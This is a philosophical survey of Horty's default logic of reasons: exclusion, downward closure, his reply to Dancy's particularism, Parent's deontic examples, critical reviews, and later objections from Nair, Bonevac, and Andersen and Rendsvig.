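Horty did not always use a separate predicate for exclusion. Reasons can become weaker without disappearing, and it is natural to think of exclusion as the extreme case of this weakening. If Rachael had said only that Eric's eyesight was poor, his claim to have seen a bird would still count, but for less. If his eyesight were even worse, the claim might count for nothing.

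Horty lists several writers who take this view. The legal theorist Stephen Perry describes an excluded reason as one with "zero weight". The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy asks why a reason that can be weakened could not be weakened to nothing. Mark Schroeder, another moral philosopher, calls the idea the "undercutting hypothesis". Horty's own 2007 article, *Reasons as Defaults*, formalizes it by defining an undercut default as one whose priority falls below a certain threshold. With this definition, a logic that can already reach conclusions about priority can handle exclusion with few additions.

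The trouble is that a threshold never excludes a default without also excluding everything weaker. If δ2 is below the threshold and δ1 is below δ2, then by transitivity δ1 is below the threshold too. Horty calls this property downward closure and tests it on a theory with three defaults, where δ3 outranks δ2 and δ2 outranks δ1:

- δ1 is A → P,
- δ2 is B → ¬P,
- δ3 is C → Out(δ2).

A, B and C are established facts. On Horty's first interpretation, they are statements by three mathematicians, and the priorities reflect how reliable each mathematician is. The first says he has proved a conjecture P, and the second says she has proved ¬P. The third, the most reliable, says the second is too unreliable to trust. The first is even less reliable than the second, so you shouldn't trust him either, and downward closure correctly gives this result.

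On the second interpretation, the statements are orders to a soldier. A captain orders the soldier to do P, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel orders the soldier to ignore the major. The colonel has not told the soldier to ignore the captain, so it seems the soldier should now obey the captain. But with a threshold, excluding the major's order would also exclude the orders of the captain and every lieutenant and sergeant.

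With the predicate Out, the soldier reaches the right conclusion. Nothing opposes the colonel's order (δ3), so it belongs to any proper scenario, and it excludes the major's order (δ2). The major's order is then not triggered and cannot defeat the captain's (δ1), even though the major outranks the captain. The only proper scenario is therefore {δ1, δ3}, and the soldier does P. Without the colonel's order, δ2 would have defeated δ1 and the soldier would not have done P.

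On its own, the new definition would wrongly lead you to believe the least reliable of the three mathematicians. Horty corrects this by adding downward closure to W in such cases, so that excluding a default also excludes every default it outranks. The only proper scenario is then {δ3}, and you draw no conclusion about the conjecture. Because downward closure is optional, the predicate can handle both cases.

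A defender of the threshold could reply that the colonel's order lowers the priority of the major's order below that of the captain's. The threshold could then lie between the two and exclude only the major's order. This is consistent, and a logic with variable priorities can express it. But unlike Horty's solution, it changes priorities that are supposed to represent rank in this example, even though the major still outranks the captain.

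### Exclusion by weaker reasons

A weaker reason can't rebut a stronger one, but whether it can exclude one is less clear. Suppose Rachael is less reliable than Eric and says he is unreliable. On Horty's definitions, her statement excludes his. The two statements don't contradict each other, since his is about Tweety and hers is about him, so his greater reliability makes no difference. Nair and Horty find it hard to see why strength should matter when the two are talking about different things, but they admit that the result can seem odd.

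Pollock requires an undercutter to be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts. He defends this with the principle that a belief unjustified by one standard is also unjustified by any higher standard. Weaker undercutters would violate this principle. By a low standard, Rachael's statement would count and would undercut Eric's, leaving the belief that Tweety is a bird unjustified. By a higher standard that only Eric's statement met, Rachael's would no longer count, and the belief would be justified.

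Horty rejects Pollock's principle, using an example from law, where standards of evidence vary. Suppose a credible witness places a suspect at the scene of a crime, and a jailhouse snitch says that the witness was drunk that night. An investigator with lax standards might believe the snitch and disregard the witness, but a court with stricter standards might refuse to hear the snitch, and then the witness's testimony would stand. The higher standard would support a conclusion that the lower one did not, which makes the principle doubtful. Horty leaves open how to represent changing standards of evidence in the logic.

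In other settings, weaker reasons clearly should not exclude stronger ones. A captain has no authority to tell a soldier to ignore a major. Let δ1 be the captain's order, A → Out(δ2), and let δ2 be the major's order, B → P, with δ2 the stronger. With these defaults, the only proper scenario is {δ1}, so the soldier ignores the major. Horty tentatively suggests protecting the major's order by adding to its conclusion a ban on ignoring it, so that δ2 becomes B → (P ∧ ¬Out(δ2)). The two orders then contradict each other, and Horty gives {δ2} as the proper scenario.

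That scenario is proper, but {δ1} is still proper too on the definitions in Horty's slides. A soldier who has accepted the captain's order has excluded all of δ2, including the ban on ignoring the major's order. The major's order is then not triggered, so it can't defeat the captain's. One remedy is to leave δ2 as B → P and make the ban a separate default, δ3, B → ¬Out(δ2), which also outranks δ1. The captain's order does not exclude δ3, so δ3 defeats it, and {δ2, δ3} is the only proper scenario. A colonel could still exclude the major's order, because the colonel's order would outrank δ3. But if the captain also orders the soldier to ignore δ3, the scenario in which the soldier obeys the captain becomes proper again.

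## The case against moral particularism, and how critics judged the theory

Moral particularists hold that moral thinking does not depend on principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, bases his argument on reason holism, the view that a reason for something in one situation may be no reason for it, or a reason against it, in another. Horty accepts holism but denies that particularism follows from it.

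### Dancy's argument and Horty's reply

Dancy begins with reasons for belief, where he thinks hardly anyone disputes holism. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks it would be surprising if reasons for action behaved differently, and he gives moral examples in which they change in the same way. A principle, as he understands it, names a feature that always counts in the same direction. If features change their force from one situation to another, there are no sound principles of this kind, and moral thinking cannot depend on them.

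Holism allows some reasons to stay constant across cases. Parent gives Dancy's example, that an act would cause gratuitous pain to an unwilling victim. Particularism is also not a form of relativism, since particularists think that each particular act either is or is not obligatory. They deny only that anyone can turn the answer into a rule for other cases. Parent also dismisses the objection that "there are no moral principles" refutes itself by being a principle. The claim describes what morality is like and doesn't tell anyone how to act.

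Horty replies that principles might be defaults. The drug example then needs three of them:

- δ1 is "looks red → red",
- δ2 is "looks red and took the drug → blue",
- δ3 is "took the drug → Out(δ1)", which excludes δ1.

If you haven't taken the drug, only δ1 is triggered, and the object's looking red is a reason to believe it is red. If you have, δ3 excludes δ1, the only proper scenario is {δ2, δ3}, and you conclude that the object is blue. Its looking red is no longer any reason to believe it is red. The same three general rules give both results, so a system of principles can produce holism, and Dancy's inference fails.

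Dancy says that the red appearance becomes a reason to believe the object is blue, whereas in Horty's version the reason is the appearance together with the drug. The difference seems small, since someone who takes the drug for granted would naturally mention only the appearance.

Dancy could answer that defaults are not principles in his sense, because they don't always count the same way. That is true, but it leaves him with a much weaker conclusion. Morality could still consist of general rules that people learn, state and apply to new cases, which is most of what his opponents wanted. Horty's reply shows that holism and principles are compatible, but it doesn't show that anyone uses defaults in moral thinking.

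Horty himself accepts a moderate particularism. People handle most everyday cases by applying principles they already have, but sometimes those principles give an answer that seems wrong, and people have to revise them. They need not follow a further principle to do this. Judgements about particular cases therefore still have an important role in correcting principles.

### The borrowed book

In Dancy's best-known moral example, you borrow a book from a friend and then learn that the friend stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender. Dancy thinks that here it is no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by the library's claim.

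Let δ1 be the default "borrowed from friend → return to friend" and δ2 the default "stolen from library → return to library". They conflict because one can't return the same book to both. A third default, δ3, is "stolen from library → Out(δ1)", which excludes δ1 from consideration. Under Horty's definitions, the case has at least five distinct readings, depending on which defaults one includes and how one ranks them.

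| Reading | Is the loan a reason to return the book to your friend? | What you ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| δ1 and δ2, with δ1 stronger | yes | return it to your friend |
| δ1 and δ2, unranked | yes | depends on the account of ought |
| δ1 and δ2, with δ2 stronger | yes, but a defeated one | return it to the library |
| δ1, δ2 and δ3 | no | return it to the library |
| δ1 and δ3 only | no | nothing follows |

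Dancy's reading is the fourth. It recommends the same action as the third, but the two differ if the library writes the book off and waives its claim, which excludes δ2. On the third reading, nothing then defeats δ1, so you ought to return the book to your friend. On the fourth, the theft still excludes δ1, so you have no reason to return it to the friend who stole it.

Parent formalizes the example with the third reading and says that the loan is not a reason, because Parent counts only the premises of accepted defaults as reasons. By Horty's definition, a defeated reason is still a reason, so the third reading is not an example of holism, and Horty needs exclusion to produce one.

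### Duties that arise from broken duties

Parent endorses Horty's reply to Dancy and looks for further support in deontic logic, the logic of obligation. He considers contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when someone has failed to meet another obligation. In Roderick Chisholm's example, your neighbours need help. You ought to go and help them, and if you go, you ought to tell them you are coming. If you don't go, you ought not to tell them you are coming. Parent says that your obligation to go is normally a reason to tell them, but stops being one once it is settled that you won't go, even though the obligation remains in force.

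Horty's logic gives the right instructions. If the facts don't settle whether you go, then in the only proper scenario you go and tell them. If the facts include your not going, then in the only proper scenario you don't tell them. But this case illustrates holism less clearly than the drug example does. The premise of the rule about telling is that you go, which is false in the second situation. On anyone's view, a rule with a false premise provides no reason. Parent gets a feature that is constant across both situations by speaking of the obligation to go, but that obligation isn't part of the formal rule.

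Horty's logic and Parent's own agree on these examples but can disagree when more than two rules collide. Parent illustrates this with chemotherapy, which can lower a patient's white blood cell count to a dangerous level. Given the patient's data, there are three rules:

- δ1, the weakest, says to postpone the next session.
- δ2, which is stronger, says to hold it on schedule.
- δ3, the strongest, says that if the session goes ahead, doctors should use a drug to keep the white cell count safe.

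Normally the doctors hold the session and give the drug, but some patients are allergic to it. For these patients, Horty's logic, with the stricter definition of defeat, sets δ3 aside because the facts rule out its conclusion. That leaves δ2 to defeat δ1, so the session goes ahead without the drug. Parent's logic compares whole sets of rules that can be satisfied together. One set contains only δ2, and the other contains δ1 and δ3, because a doctor who postpones the session does not violate the rule about the drug. The second set ranks higher because it contains the strongest rule, so the doctors postpone, which seems the better advice.

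Parent suggests that Horty's answer would be right for beliefs. Suppose students are usually adults and adults usually have jobs. Learning that a particular student has no job is no reason to doubt that the student is an adult. A default about beliefs can have an exception, but someone deciding what to do may want to avoid triggering a rule that they would then break. If so, practical and epistemic reasons behave differently, contrary to what both Dancy and Horty assume.

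Horty suggested a solution to Parent. A rule A → B, which applies only once A holds, can be rewritten as ⊤ → (A ⊃ B), an unconditional command to make the conditional true. With the chemotherapy rules rewritten this way, Horty's logic also implies that the session should be postponed. But the rewritten rules can be used backwards, sometimes with silly results. Suppose you should wear a raincoat if it rains and your best suit if it doesn't, but the suit is in the laundry. The rewritten rules imply that you should wear a raincoat whatever the weather. Parent would therefore rewrite rules only when the ordinary form gives a bad result, and admits that some readers will find this ad hoc.

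Parent's logic has its own trouble with Horty's example of Beth, a new Microsoft employee. The weakest default is that Microsoft employees are millionaires, a stronger one is that new employees have less than half a million dollars, and the strongest is that Beth has half a million. In Parent's logic, the middle default is dropped and it follows that Beth is a millionaire. Parent says that in Horty's logic it follows only that she has half a million. That is true on the simple definition of defeat, where the middle default still defeats the weakest even though it is itself defeated by the strongest. But Parent uses the stricter definition, on which the middle default can't defeat the weakest, because a reasoner would have to give up the strongest default to use it that way, and the definition doesn't allow this. So it follows in Horty's logic too that Beth is a millionaire.

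### The reviews

Thomason writes in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that Horty's formal work raises the discussion of reasons and oughts "to an entirely new level of clarity", and he finds the same clarity in the chapter on particularism. In a review in *Analysis* (2014), which the bookseller Akademika quotes, Paul Saka calls the theory "a new and valuable contribution" to logic and philosophy and is impressed by how many kinds of interaction it can model. Besides defeat and exclusion, these include enabling and intensifying, which Dancy distinguishes from being a reason. Jonathan Way, in a review of the collection *Weighing Reasons* (2016), illustrates them with the example of Annie, who needs help. Your ability to help her may enable her need to be a reason for you to do so, and the absence of anyone else may make that reason stronger.

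Mark Schroeder reviewed the book in *Ethics* (2012) and Stephen Finlay in *The Philosophical Review* (2015). Schroeder also wrote an endorsement, describing much of the earlier work on how reasons combine as naive. Dancy's endorsement was more surprising, because he had thought that nobody could analyse what a reason is. He now accepted that "a reason is a premise of a triggered default rule". Endorsements are publicity, and Dancy's does not address particularism, but it is a large concession on the definition of a reason. Andersen and Rendsvig, citing Bonevac's *Defaulting on Reasons* (2018), say that philosophers now count Horty's account among the standard views of the logic of reasons.

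Thomason's reservations are about what happens before and after the reasoning that Horty describes. A reasoner must first acquire defaults. Legislators can write them into regulations, but individuals have to learn them, and Thomason doubts that anyone has even the beginnings of a good theory of how they do so. There are good models of how people learn probabilities, but a default isn't a probability, not even a high one, and it is unclear how evidence against a default differs from a mere exception to it. A penguin is an exception to "birds fly", but some number of flightless birds ought to make us give up the rule.

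Whenever Dancy finds a situation in which a feature fails to count as a reason, Horty can keep the principle and add a default that excludes the principle in that situation. This is reasonable in the drug example, because we understand how the drug affects the way things look. But if Horty can always make this move, no example could count against a principle, and the survival of principles would offer little reassurance. Horty's moderate particularism allows people to revise their principles, but he does not explain when they should do so rather than add an exception.

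Thomason points out that to act, an agent needs goals and plans as well as oughts. Goals depend partly on desires, which, like defaults, have exceptions and can conflict. But goals also have to fit with what is feasible and permissible, and Thomason thinks the interaction between desires and these constraints is poorly understood. Planning might produce several coherent plans, much as a default theory can produce several extensions, but neither of the usual ways of handling several extensions would then work. Choosing a plan at random ignores the fact that some are better than others, and keeping only what all the plans have in common may not leave a coherent plan. For example, if one plan for getting to lunch is to take a taxi and another is to take a train, the part they share doesn't include a way to get there.

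### Adding reasons up

Ranking reasons without giving them weights creates a problem, which Nair and Horty illustrate with a wedding. Max would rather not go because the wedding is at an inconvenient time, but two of his aunts, Olive and Petunia, will be there. The inconvenience outranks the chance to see either aunt alone, but seeing both would be worth the trip. In Horty's logic, the default about inconvenience defeats each default about an aunt, so Max stays at home. The stricter definition of defeat doesn't help, since it too requires each default about an aunt to be stronger than the one about inconvenience.

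Adding a further default, "Olive and Petunia will be there → go", and ranking it above the inconvenience yields the conclusion that Max should go to the wedding, but it doesn't explain why the new default is stronger than the two old ones. Nair and Horty find it implausible that the reason to see both aunts has nothing to do with the reasons to see each. But it is hard to say how the combined reason could be derived from its parts. Suppose two symptoms suggest different diseases that the same drug treats. Each symptom is a reason to give the drug, but together they may suggest a third disease for which the drug is wrong. Dancy compares reasons to rats, which "may in fact turn and fight among themselves" even when they seem to be on the same side.

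Way describes an example of Horty's that causes the same trouble for people who simply add up weights. Heat and rain may each count against going for a run, but a run in warm rain might be quite pleasant. Nair answers that reasons add up only when they are non-derivative, that is, when they don't get their force from other reasons. Heat and rain presumably count only because they would make the run unpleasant, so there is no need to add them. But derivative reasons sometimes do add up. If paying a toll lets you go to both a restaurant and a film, you have more reason to pay than if it got you only to the restaurant. Way reports that Nair concedes the proposal needs more work.

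The best defence of Horty here is that his logic can represent both patterns. A separate default for each combination of reasons can favour the wedding in Max's case and oppose the drug in the patient's. According to Nair and Horty, who know of no successful account, Pollock and Schroeder also leave the strength of a combination unexplained. But a reasoner with ten reasons on one side would need to rank a great many combinations, and the theory offers no guidance on how to rank them. This is a serious gap for anyone who hoped the theory would explain how separate reasons work together.

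### Reasons that leave a choice

Bonevac (2017), in *Free choice reasons*, raises another objection with a puzzle from the medieval philosopher John Buridan. Suppose I promised you a horse, and I own two, Blackie and Tawny. My promise is a reason to give you one of them, and the puzzle is whether it is also a reason to give you Blackie.

The natural default is "promise → Blackie or Tawny". It correctly implies that I ought to give you one or the other. But it provides no reason to give you Blackie in particular, even though I would surely mention my promise if you asked why I was leading Blackie to your stable. Horty's logic cannot derive a default about Blackie from the original one, because its conclusions are never defaults. If we add "promise → Blackie" and "promise → Tawny", both are triggered and nothing opposes either, so the logic implies that I ought to give you both horses. If I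 had more horses, I would owe you all of them. Bonevac calls this the Greedy Reasons Problem.

The problem also affects an earlier theory that Bonevac developed with Nicholas Asher and Michael Morreau, and is more serious there. Adding to that theory the principle that a reason to do one thing or another is a reason to do each turns a promise of a horse into a reason to give you the plague. Free choices are also very common. If I owe you a dollar, I have to pay with particular coins or notes, but I don't owe you those particular ones.

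A defender of Horty could keep both specific defaults and add a stronger one against giving away more than one horse. On the stricter definition of defeat, there are then two proper scenarios, one for each horse, and on the disjunctive account of ought, I must give you exactly one. Each horse is also the object of a reason, as Bonevac wants. But the promise is no reason against giving you two horses, so the extra default has to come from something else, such as my need for the other horse. If I had no use for either, the theory would again require me to give you both.

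Bonevac's own solution is to distinguish having some reason from having a reason on balance. I have some reason to give you Blackie, but I may not have a reason on balance if Blackie is my favourite and Tawny would suit you better.

### Letting untriggered rules count

Philosophers have continued to use default logic, as in Frederik Andersen's 2024 paper on modelling deep disagreement. Andersen and Rasmus Rendsvig have also proposed changing the basic assumption that a default has no influence until it is triggered. Their example is again a wedding, with only you and Aunt Petunia invited, and you don't know whether she will go. You have a reason to go if she does, because you like her company, and also if she doesn't, because otherwise there will be no guests.

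In Horty's logic neither default is triggered, so you have no reason to go and reach no conclusion. Andersen and Rendsvig think you should go, because you would have a reason to go either way. In their version, a reasoner who accepts a default A → B may also believe the ordinary conditional A ⊃ B without knowing whether A is true, unless something interferes. The two conditionals about Petunia then together entail that you go.

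Andersen and Rendsvig's approach carries a greater risk of false beliefs. Someone who accepts the default that struck matches ignite, and knows nothing else, will believe that this match will ignite if struck, which implies that it will ignite if it is wet and struck. Andersen and Rendsvig accept this, and say that a person who strikes a wet match and gets no flame can then revise the default. They add that a reasoner with such beliefs can at least plan how to light a fire, whereas Horty's reasoner has no view about what striking a match would do until someone strikes it.
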